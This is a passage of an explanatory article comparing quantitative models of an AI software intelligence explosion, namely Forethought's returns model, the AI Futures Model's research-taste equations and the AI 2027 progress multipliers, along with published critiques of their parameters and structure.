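- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools for the AI to use, raise r to about 4.
- Experiment compute no longer grows once hardware is fixed, which lowers r to about 3.
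- Past researchers could look for algorithms that worked only on the newest, largest computers. With fixed hardware they can't, and a slower estimate of progress from OpenAI, which partly allows for this, brings r to 1.7.
- Returns probably get worse as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden subtract another 0.5 for the progress they expect by 2030.

Converting intelligence into copies also affects the starting speed. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. The authors shorten this to six months to include improvements after training, then halve it to get the three-month doubling time, because they count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labour.

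Without the factor of 2 for smarter AIs, but with the other adjustments, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow after full automation. The model's median prediction of acceleration therefore depends on how many extra workers an increase in intelligence counts as. Davidson and Houlden still consider it fairly likely that r exceeds 1 when they count only the gain from copies that need less compute to run, but they use a different set of adjustments. It is a separate question whether intelligence should be measured in workers at all.

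Eth and Davidson draw on evidence from more kinds of software, but their estimates of r are no more certain. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition has a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, and get r ≈ 4. They suggest taking this "with an especially large grain of salt". Their best guess of r for AI software is 1 to 4 under recent conditions and 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware is fixed and humans don't decide to prevent it.

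### The forecasts

To turn the median case into probabilities, Forethought ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with parameters drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
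| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial value of r is above 1 in about 60 percent of the draws. Software advances produce at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year in 57 percent of the simulations, and within four months in 41 percent. They produce at least ten years' worth within one year in 18 percent of the simulations, and within four months in 12 percent. Davidson and Houlden recommend rounding the four simulation results to about 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent, since at most one significant figure "should be taken seriously".

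For scale, they note that three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The simulated progress would start from AIs that already match human researchers.

Software has to make up for the progress that hardware would normally contribute, so achieving three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The median initial speed-up already exceeds that, so r only has to be high enough to keep progress from slowing much. Achieving ten years of progress in one requires software to improve twenty times as fast on average. That usually takes an r well above 1 and a distant ceiling on software improvement, and the authors think these two conditions are unlikely to hold together. They also say that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without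 "a major paradigm shift".

The results hold up under two changes to the model. The first change accounts for the possibility that AIs may have to retrain their successors from scratch. As progress accelerates, they would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This changes each of the four probabilities by no more than two percentage points. The second change adds the years before full automation, when AI gradually speeds up research. It makes the explosion somewhat more dramatic, probably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

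### Limitations and the argument over the numbers

Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation". It extrapolates from the research effort that past software improvements required, and does not represent how AIs would make the next one, whether by inventing algorithms or by generating better training data. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses development to check that a new system is safe, and that increases in effective compute continue to improve AI as much as they have in recent years.

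The estimates could be too low or too high. Fixed compute is a conservative assumption, since a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would presumably keep buying chips. But AIs that fell just short of full automation may already have found the easiest improvements, leaving fewer for their successors.

Some readers thought these caveats were inadequate. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that its length, growth model and Monte Carlo simulation made it seem far more rigorous than the evidence justified. His main example was the estimate of how far software could improve before reaching its limits. The authors had guessed that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient as it is in humans, and he saw no reason why the upper figure shouldn't be 3,000 or 3 million. Another reader added that a calculation can't be more accurate than its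 least accurate input, and that an honest guess might be just as useful.

Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he and Houlden had tried to estimate each input in several ways. He argued that writing the guesses down as a model showed him what they implied and let other people substitute their own. He conceded that the limits of software were especially speculative and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation. But he maintained that the paper did contain some evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of progress means making AI roughly ten billion times as efficient, which is more than many technologies have achieved in their whole history, and r could easily fall below 1 along the way.

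The disagreement is partly about presentation, and the critic has a point there, because a reader who sees "57 percent" will probably remember it as a finding. But the model's simplicity makes it easy to see which guesses matter. When another commenter suggested that the limits might be further away, Davidson raised the upper bound by a factor of a million and reran the simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15 percent. So the shakiest parameter affects the forecast of an extreme explosion much more than the forecast of a moderate one.

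Like GATE, the model uses a single variable for both how efficiently an AI runs and how capable it is. Another commenter objected to this, and Davidson agreed that most of the progress after full automation would probably come from smarter AIs rather than extra copies, even though the model counts copies.

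## A model that makes research taste a separate variable

If smarter AIs will drive most of the progress after full automation, a modeller can represent their judgement directly instead of converting it into extra workers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) do this in *AI Futures Model*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*. They divide AI research into coding, which means implementing experiments, and research taste, which means deciding what to try and learning from experiments. They expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. The number of parallel workers, which is Forethought's unit, seems to them a much less natural measure.

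The model still has a task fraction, but only for coding. Research taste has its own scale, and the same equations apply before and after full automation.

### From coding labour to experiments

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, following the S-shaped curve that crosses 100 percent. AI can do a task only once effective compute reaches the level that task requires. Above that level, the work AI does on the task with a given amount of computing power keeps rising as a power of effective compute. The coding part is therefore a task model much like Davidson's, with an extensive and an intensive margin. Its substitution exponent is −2, so a surplus of work on one coding task does little to make up for a shortage on another.

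The result is a total quantity of coding labour, L. The modellers raise L to the power 0.5 as a parallelization penalty, so a hundred times as much coding labour has the same effect as coders who work ten times as fast. They then combine it with experiment compute, C, to get experiment throughput, X, the rate at which the company can carry out experiments:

X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

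Here α sets the relative weight of compute and labour, and the exponent 0.65 gives compute its own diminishing returns. The median estimate of ρ, the substitution exponent, is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87. That is close to the elasticity of 1 in Forethought's Cobb-Douglas formula, in which extra labour always helps. The small difference matters a great deal after full automation, because at any elasticity below 1, throughput approaches a ceiling that depends on experiment compute as labour grows.

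The table shows what happens when coding labour grows but experiment compute stays fixed. It uses an α of 0.7, chosen for illustration because it puts the ceiling at almost exactly 10.

| Coding labour, relative to the start | Experiment throughput, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

If a company already has 10,000 times its original coding labour, another hundredfold increase raises its throughput by only about 40 percent. How much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is very uncertain, and the modellers' 90 percent range is 2 to 201 times.

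### How taste enters the equations

The next step multiplies experiment throughput by taste, T, to get research effort, and research effort improves software:

rate of change of S = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is software efficiency, and β is again the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Better software increases effective compute, which improves AI coding ability and AI taste, and these then improve the software further.

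Because taste multiplies throughput, doubling taste doubles research effort in every row of the table, including the last. A company with unlimited coders and a fixed stock of chips can't run more experiments, but it can still choose better ones. Research in the model can therefore keep speeding up after AI has taken over all the coding.

The modellers measure taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. They set the median researcher's taste at 1 and the 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7. They assume taste follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

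The model places AIs on the same scale. Each doubling of effective compute moves an AI up by a constant number of standard deviations, which multiplies its taste by a constant factor. An upper limit on taste eventually slows this growth but makes little difference near the human range. Applying the same curve to AIs far above the best human is an extrapolation.

In this model, an AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is the average across the humans and AIs choosing experiments. An all-human company averages about 1.09, slightly above the median because a few people are much better than the rest. If the AI reaches the median human's taste and replaces the lower half of the staff, the average rises only to 1.23. When the AI is better than 84 percent of the researchers, the average is 1.6. Once the AI matches the 99.9th percentile, it has replaced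 nearly everyone, and the average is 3.7. From then on, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

Because the model averages research taste across AIs, a thousand AIs and a billion AIs with the same taste choose experiments equally well. Running them faster doesn't improve their choices either. Quantity and serial speed affect progress only through coding labour, where the parallelization penalty and the ceiling on throughput reduce their value. Quality has no comparable penalty. This follows from how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the equations, not from running the model. Kokotajlo says he wants to think more about limits on serial speed, since the model currently assumes that experiment compute will be the constraint.

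### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

Suppose a company has reached full automation, has a fixed amount of compute and gets no further benefit from extra coding. Experiment throughput is then constant, and only taste can improve. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only through better software, so taste is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the equation for software progress gives

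percentage growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Software progress accelerates if m is larger than β, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and it slows if m is smaller. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, because the equation would reach infinity in a finite time if taste had no limits.

They track acceleration by how long uplift, their name for the progress multiplier, takes to double. If throughput is constant, uplift doubles each time taste doubles, and taste doubles with every 1/m doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of uplift therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

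In the median case with Lifland's parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient, taste doubles and further gains become about 2.4 times as hard to find. Because research effort doubles while the difficulty rises 2.4 times, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling of uplift takes six months, the fifth takes about a year.

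The ratio m/β plays the same role as Forethought's returns parameter r. It is about 0.8 here, compared with Forethought's median r of 1.2, which would make each doubling of uplift about 11 percent shorter than the last. In the takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027*, each doubling was about 30 percent shorter than the last.

Two estimates determine m: the ratio of the top researcher's taste to the median researcher's, and the rate at which AI taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute most of the change since *AI 2027* to their new estimate of this rate. They based it on how fast AIs had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures, since nobody had a long record of AI research taste. That is a reasonable stand-in, but it means the most important number in the takeoff model comes mainly from skills other than research taste.

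### Less demanding milestones

The model's equations produce smooth curves, and the modellers place named milestones along them. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI that, if placed in a present-day company, would be as productive by itself as all the company's human coders working without AI, and would use no more than 5 percent of the company's compute.

A superhuman AI researcher can also match the taste of the company's top human researcher, using 1 percent of the company's compute for this part of the work. At that point, AI research no longer needs humans. The *AI 2027* forecast defined the term more strictly, as an AI workforce equivalent to having 30 times as many of the company's best researchers, each working 30 times faster. Its superhuman coder had to meet the same standard in coding.

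Without the two factors of 30, the new milestones mark the point where AI can replace people, without also requiring a huge increase in research labour. Some progress that *AI 2027* required before its milestone can therefore come after the new one. The new model's forecast of the time from automated coder to superintelligence covers more development than a forecast that starts from a superhuman coder, so a reader who compares the two directly will overestimate how much the forecasters changed their minds.

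The later milestones depend on how much human researchers differ. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's top researcher as the top researcher is above the median one. If the top researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 9.3 above the median. If gains didn't slow near the limits of taste, that AI would get about 51 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, because each 3.1 standard deviations multiplies the value by 3.7.

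Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is defined by the same rule, applied to virtually all cognitive tasks and measured in units of the gap between the best human and the median professional. The equations don't cover law or medicine, so the modellers have to translate progress in AI research into general ability, a step they describe as very rough.

### The December 2025 forecasts

On taste alone, progress slows in the median case but accelerates in 38 percent of simulations with Lifland's parameters. In 17 percent, it accelerates at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The model also gives a 38 percent chance that the path from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as the earlier forecast's median, but the two 38 percent figures are separate results that match by coincidence.

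In the full model, a company can reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity, because growing compute raises the ceiling on experiments and better coding still helps a little. The simulated gap between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence can be as short as a few months, but in some simulations the intelligence explosion fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more compute.

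The modellers then adjusted the output by judgement. The table gives Lifland's figures for the time from automated coder to superintelligence.

| | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than three years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's median was shorter still, at a year and a half. Lifland had two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts. First, the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could matter a lot within three years even if software progress alone were slowing. Second, it treats the balance between labour and compute as fixed, whereas a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments. He thought unknown mistakes in the model were probably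 a reason to expect a slower takeoff, but gave them less weight.

These adjustments cut the median by more than half, so Lifland's forecast depends heavily on considerations outside the equations. Kokotajlo calls the model the best available account of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts its forecast of takeoff speed less than its date for the automated coder. He also thinks that, for now, arguments about how to model takeoff matter more than better estimates of individual parameters.

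Kokotajlo questions the model's link between early and fast takeoffs. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent accelerate more sharply on taste alone than the *AI 2027* forecast did, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. This is partly because the modellers assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly in taste. Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

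The time from automated coder to superintelligence is most sensitive to how fast AI taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs can stretch this time beyond six and a half years at the pessimistic end of their ranges, including the taste AI already has when it automates coding. Kokotajlo checked that input against his intuition. With his settings, AI reaches the taste of a median company researcher at about the time it makes coding ten times faster in serial terms, and he thought this "sounds about right".

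### Revisions in 2026

Most of the year's changes concerned the path to the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In February, Kwa had objected in a note for METR that a single assumption about time horizons (the length of coding task AI can complete) could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) addressed this problem by adding two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI company revenue. All three methods gave similar answers.

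The August update also changed the takeoff part of the model. In the December version, a better algorithm immediately made the company's AIs more capable. The new version simulates the leading AI's training run, so the company benefits from a new algorithm only after training a model with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and reduces the chance of a very fast one. Retraining made little difference in Forethought's model.

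Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste, pointed the other way. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, performed as well as "expert humans" on tasks with checkable answers. But choosing a research direction seldom has a checkable answer, and outsiders couldn't examine the evaluation because P-Zero hadn't published it when Lifland and colleagues wrote. Lifland still raised his estimates of how fast AI taste improves (from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale) and of the ratio of top to median human taste (from 3.7 to 4).

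Since m is proportional to the improvement rate times the logarithm of that ratio, we can roughly estimate what the new values imply. For the table, we assume that December's m of 0.248 corresponds to Lifland's earlier pair of values, and we keep his December β of 0.315 for everyone.

| Estimates | Rate of taste improvement | Top-to-median ratio | Implied m | Length of each uplift doubling, relative to the last |
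|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On this calculation, Lifland's median case still slows slightly on taste alone, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's accelerate. Halstead's and Kokotajlo's own values of β may differ from Lifland's, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But colleagues who share a model and largely the same evidence can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of fairly small differences in how fast they expect taste to improve.

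Kokotajlo and Lifland again shortened the model's takeoff to reach their own forecasts. Halstead made adjustments in both directions. To allow for AI's effect on hardware, he limited the time from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He drew the limit for each simulation at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown steps that AIs can only do one after another, he gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum. Until recently the model left out retraining time, and according to the update, there might be similar omissions that its authors haven't noticed.

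The forecasts are now also explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government slowdown.

### Kwa's objections to the structure

After discussing the model with Lifland and a colleague, Kwa published a list of doubts about how it represents research. One is that it averages taste across a company's researchers. In the model, the very best researchers make up perhaps 0.3 percent of the staff and have 3.7 times the median taste, so they barely affect the average. Kwa suspects they contribute far more in practice because they set research directions for everyone else.

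Lifland replied that the simplest fix would be to replace the average with another way of combining researchers. The team had meant to do this but ran out of time. He expected a more faithful version to be complicated, because it would have to give each human and AI a separate budget of experiment compute. He added that the model also ignores the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other.

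If Kwa is right, the model probably overstates the benefit of replacing human researchers with AIs of top human taste. Because the model averages researchers' taste, that replacement raises the company's taste from 1.09 to 3.7, about 3.4 times. A company whose best people already choose the important experiments has much less to gain until AI surpasses them. After that, the averaging matters less, because AIs with superhuman taste make all the choices anyway. The error would mainly affect the time between automated coder and superhuman AI researcher.

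Kwa also doubts that the throughput formula holds when labour and compute take extreme values. The modellers estimated its parameters by asking how research would change if human researchers had, for example, ten times the compute or unlimited labour. A superhuman AI researcher might learn to run experiments that need much less compute, or coordinate its copies well enough to reduce the parallelization penalty. Either would raise throughput above what the formula allows. Lifland agreed that, ideally, the model would at least have different penalties for AIs and humans. Kwa wasn't sure whether these improvements differed from better taste. If they don't, a higher value for taste would already cover them.

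He raised a deeper doubt about whether coding and taste are separate skills. They may be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks such as fixing a function to large ones such as planning a year of research. If so, AI would acquire taste by extending its coding ability to longer and longer tasks, and the separate curve for taste would not describe a distinct skill. The model would still need some quantity that grows after full automation, but estimates of how fast AI improves at longer tasks might be a better basis for estimating it than comparisons with human taste.

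Another reader in the same discussion questioned whether taste can improve so independently of experiments. He argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it loses value as the field moves on to problems where old lessons no longer apply. In the AI Futures Model, taste depends only on effective compute and never goes out of date. If it does go out of date, a company with a fixed supply of experiment compute would have to use some of its experiments to keep its AIs' judgement current, and would need more of them the faster the field moved. Accelerating progress would then require a higher m than the taste-only condition implies.

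## Forecasts that assign a progress multiplier to each level of capability

A forecaster can also describe an AI of a given ability and estimate directly how much faster it would make research, without using equations for labour and taste. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, estimates this for four levels of ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland were wary of relying too heavily on mathematical models to predict qualitative jumps in ability, but they saw their milestones as complementing models like Davidson's.

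This method can still be used after full automation, because forecasters can define a milestone for an AI of any ability and assign it a progress multiplier of 25, 250 or 2,000. However, it is hard to find evidence for a particular multiplier.

### A company with AI help and one without

The progress multiplier measures how many times faster an AI company improves its algorithms with help from its AIs than without it, assuming the company adds little compute in either case. If it would need five weeks without AI help to make the progress it makes in one week with it, the multiplier is 5.

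The company without AI help can still run experiments on AIs and use them in fixed roles, such as generating training data, but it can't let them choose, design or carry out experiments. It also has the human workforce that the leading company would have had if hiring had followed its past trend. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, because the smaller human workforce would make slower progress on its own.

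The multiplier accounts for compute limits but not for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, because both versions of the company face the same difficulty. A multiplier of 10 therefore doesn't mean that software improves ten times as fast as it did in 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that could have a multiplier of a million and still make very little progress if software were already close to its limits. He said the team had overlooked this in its original forecast of when AI would master coding, where it treated a doubled multiplier as doubled progress. In the takeoff forecast, he and Kokotajlo avoided the error by estimating how long humans alone would need for each stage and dividing by the multiplier at that stage.

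### Four milestones

The estimates in the table assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow afterwards.

| Milestone | Required ability | Progress multiplier | Median time to the next milestone, humans alone | Median time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each coding 30 times as fast as its best coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
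| Superhuman AI researcher | The same numbers and speed, at the level of the best researcher in all AI research | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same numbers and speed, but twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | A similar lead over the best professional at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

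Humans alone would need more than a century to get from the top of the table to the bottom, but with AI help the median time is about one year. The 80 percent interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland project that in 2027 the leading company will have computing power equal to about 10 million H100s (Nvidia's AI chip from 2022) and will use 5 percent of it to run AI researchers. That 5 percent is enough for 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher. Together, the copies do as much work as 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human.

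The required speed and numbers stay at a factor of 30 from then on, and only quality rises. The increase in the progress multiplier from 25 to 250 is therefore an estimate of how much progress speeds up when research judgement improves.

### A multiplier of 5 for superhuman coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold. Research would speed up by much less, because someone still has to decide what to test and wait for the result. They listed the ways in which a company with almost unlimited coding labour could get more research out of the same chips:

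- It can give all its chips to its most important project for a while, since they no longer sit idle while that team writes code (a factor of 1.5 to 3).
- Teams can run smaller experiments and move into research that needs less compute (1.2 to 2).
- AIs can look for bugs before an experiment starts, watch it as it runs and stop it early (1.2 to 2).
- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5).
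- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which may slow research somewhat (0.8 to 1).

Multiplying these gives 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5 and called it "just a guess".

### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

The same kind of list gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, with a 90 percent range of 130 to 1,900. It started from 5 and added seven more factors, including 2 to 8 for better taste from having more AIs think about each decision, and 1.5 to 5 for the better taste of each AI.

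Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside the estimate of 417 because it felt too high and two estimates based on surveys had come out at 26 and 24. Another survey gives a further reason to distrust it. When employees of AI companies estimated such factors one by one, the products were typically well above their direct estimates of the total speedup. But the multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of list, with no survey to check it against. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to think the 5 is also too high.

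To arrive at 26, they imagined speeding up a company's present staff and then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Multiplier so far |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with the same chips | 7 | 7 |
| The company has 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | about 53 |
| The workers are near-copies of each other | 0.25 to 0.95 | about 26 |

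The factor of 7 is so far below 30 because the chips don't speed up along with the staff. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a tenfold cut in compute reduces the pace of research to 40 percent. For a thirtyfold cut, they extended this to

0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

which they give as 22 percent, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. The expression actually equals 26 percent, so the factor should be nearly 8, but that is a small error next to the guesses around it.

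The forecasters chose the factor of 3 for extra workers by brainstorming what those workers could do when compute is scarce. The workers could design each experiment more carefully, argue about what the findings mean, and pursue theory and other work that needs few chips. The forecasters describe the last factor, which halves the result to account for lack of diversity, as a wild guess.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the estimate of 24 on the survey of AI company employees, who had put the overall speedup from 30 fast copies of each colleague at about 5. They doubled this to get the speedup in software progress alone, because about half of AI progress comes from compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher.

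Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two estimates agreed so closely, but part of the agreement comes from a factor of 2.5 that both include. Superhuman AI researchers would also be less diverse than copies of every employee, because they would mostly be copies of each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland deducted for this in only one estimate. With the same deduction, the other would fall from 24 to about 12.

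### How much rests on a few answers

The 40 percent figure comes from an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60 percent of the current pace, and answers ranged from 20 to 100 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40 percent because safety research usually needs less compute than research at a frontier company. That reason supports a lower figure, but the size of the reduction is a guess.

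The choice of answer greatly changes the result of the formula above. An answer of 20 percent makes 30-fold speed worth a factor of less than 3, 60 percent makes it worth 14 rather than 7 or 8, and 100 percent makes it worth the full 30. They also ran a Twitter poll with 185 responses, but it asked about having ten times more compute, so it is less informative about having too little.

The two forecasters also disagreed somewhat about the 7. Lifland would have raised it to about 10 because AIs can work around the clock. Kokotajlo kept it because he thought extra hours were less valuable than faster thinking.

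The factor of 2.5 for quality is based on answers from eight people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they assumed that its staff is halfway between those two extremes on a multiplicative scale and took the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

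Friends of the forecasters may well share their views, and none of them had seen a company staffed entirely by copies of its best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their polls on compute as informal, with small samples and wide error bars, but "better than nothing". That is fair, since they had little other evidence on these questions, but the polls are still weak support for a multiplier that is also the starting point for the next two.

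### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

The same eight people also estimated how much of the difference between researchers comes from taste, excluding engineering. Their median estimate was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland used this lower figure beyond the superhuman AI researcher, because by then engineering would no longer limit research.

A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so its taste is worth about 10 times (3.25 × 3.25) as much as the best human's. Multiplying 25 by 10 gives a progress multiplier of 250. Squaring the ratio magnifies any error in it. The multiplier would be 100 if the best researcher's taste were only twice the median's, and 625 if it were five times the median's.

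They estimated that reaching superintelligence would take another 1.25 jumps of the same size. At a factor of 10 per jump, this would raise the multiplier about 18-fold, to more than 4,000. They expected returns to diminish by then, so they raised it only 8-fold, to 2,000.

### Nineteen years of research in under four months

A multiplier gives a forecast only when combined with the time humans would need on their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured research in years of work at the 2025 pace. They assumed that it takes a total of 10 such years to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another 5 to build a superhuman AI researcher.

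The gap from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large. The forecasters assumed that crossing it takes two more increases of the same proportion, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to nearly 34. Subtracting 15 from 34 gives the 19 years in the table. If the earlier gap takes 10 years rather than 5, the same calculation gives 60 years. Their 80 percent range for the earlier gap was 1 to 25 years, which gives 2.3 to 380 years for the later one.

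If the multiplier stayed at 25, the company would need about nine months for these 19 years of work. But its AIs improve along the way. Let x be the share of the work already done, and let the multiplier rise exponentially with it, from 25 at the start to 250 at the end. The multiplier is then 25 × 10^x, and adding up the time for each small piece of work gives

19 × (1 − 1/10) / (25 × ln 10) ≈ 0.30 years

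which matches the reported median. The first half of the work takes about 2.7 months and the second half less than one. The same method turns the 95 human years before superintelligence into 0.16 years, again as reported. If the multiplier rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the 19 years would take only 0.19.

The simulation treats the multipliers as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. In the step-by-step estimate, their 90 percent range for the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier was 8 to 139. If the multiplier still rises tenfold, the 19 years take about 11 months when it starts at 8 and less than three weeks when it starts at 139.

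They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them gave a median estimate of 11.5 years for humans alone to complete this stage, well below 19, but a median of one year with AI help. Dividing the first median by the second gives an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were probably the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. Researchers can estimate the value of better taste by comparing colleagues, but nobody has worked at a company that had an AI better than all its staff and had to improve that AI without using it.

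### The objection from Amdahl's law

The blogger Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that multipliers this large are possible only if AI speeds up nearly every activity involved in building a model. Besides running experiments, a company has to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Suppose there are 200 such activities, and AI barely helps with ten of them, which make up 1 percent of the work. Even if the rest took no time, progress would be at most about 100 times faster.

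Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated an objection of this kind. If researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI can't speed that up, then by Amdahl's law they can at most double the number of experiments they run. But if AI picks experiments that are ten times as valuable, the company learns ten times as much from each one. Amdahl's law limits how fast a company can complete a fixed set of tasks, but better judgement lets it choose more valuable tasks.

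Newman found this unconvincing. He argued that progress isn't simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, and that choosing experiments well won't make up for every other bottleneck. He also thought AI would learn to choose experiments well only some time after learning to implement them. If so, the reply is a better defence of a multiplier of 250, where superhuman judgement is part of the definition, than of the multiplier of 5, where humans still make most of the choices.

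In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt argued that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does the whole job of the best human researcher and works 30 times as fast. It therefore can't be useless at ten necessary activities. Even if it were no better than a human at them, its speed would raise the limit in Newman's example from 100 to 3,000.

Newman conceded that he had misunderstood how much the milestones covered. He agreed that his objection was really about the few years Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps about the multiplier of 5.

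Under these definitions, activities that are hard to automate lengthen the human-only time instead of lowering the later multipliers. An AI that is excellent at 190 activities but very bad at ten hasn't reached the milestone, and its company has to keep working until it does. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the human-only time at 4 years in the median case, based largely on guesses about what the missing skills would require. They gave a 30 percent chance that the gap in skills is a scientific problem, such as AI's need for far more data than a human, and guessed that solving it would take 2 to 15 years.

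Greenblatt thought Newman should have used the scarcity of compute to argue against the multipliers. In pure mathematics, he argued, a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at a thousand times human speed, would make progress more than a thousand times faster. But AI researchers have to share chips for their experiments, so a very large multiplier requires them to get far more out of each experiment. Greenblatt considered this possible because he guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. Squaring that ratio gives 100, compared with the 10 that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their survey.

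He still considered the multipliers in *AI 2027* too high overall and the human-only times somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel out, so he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

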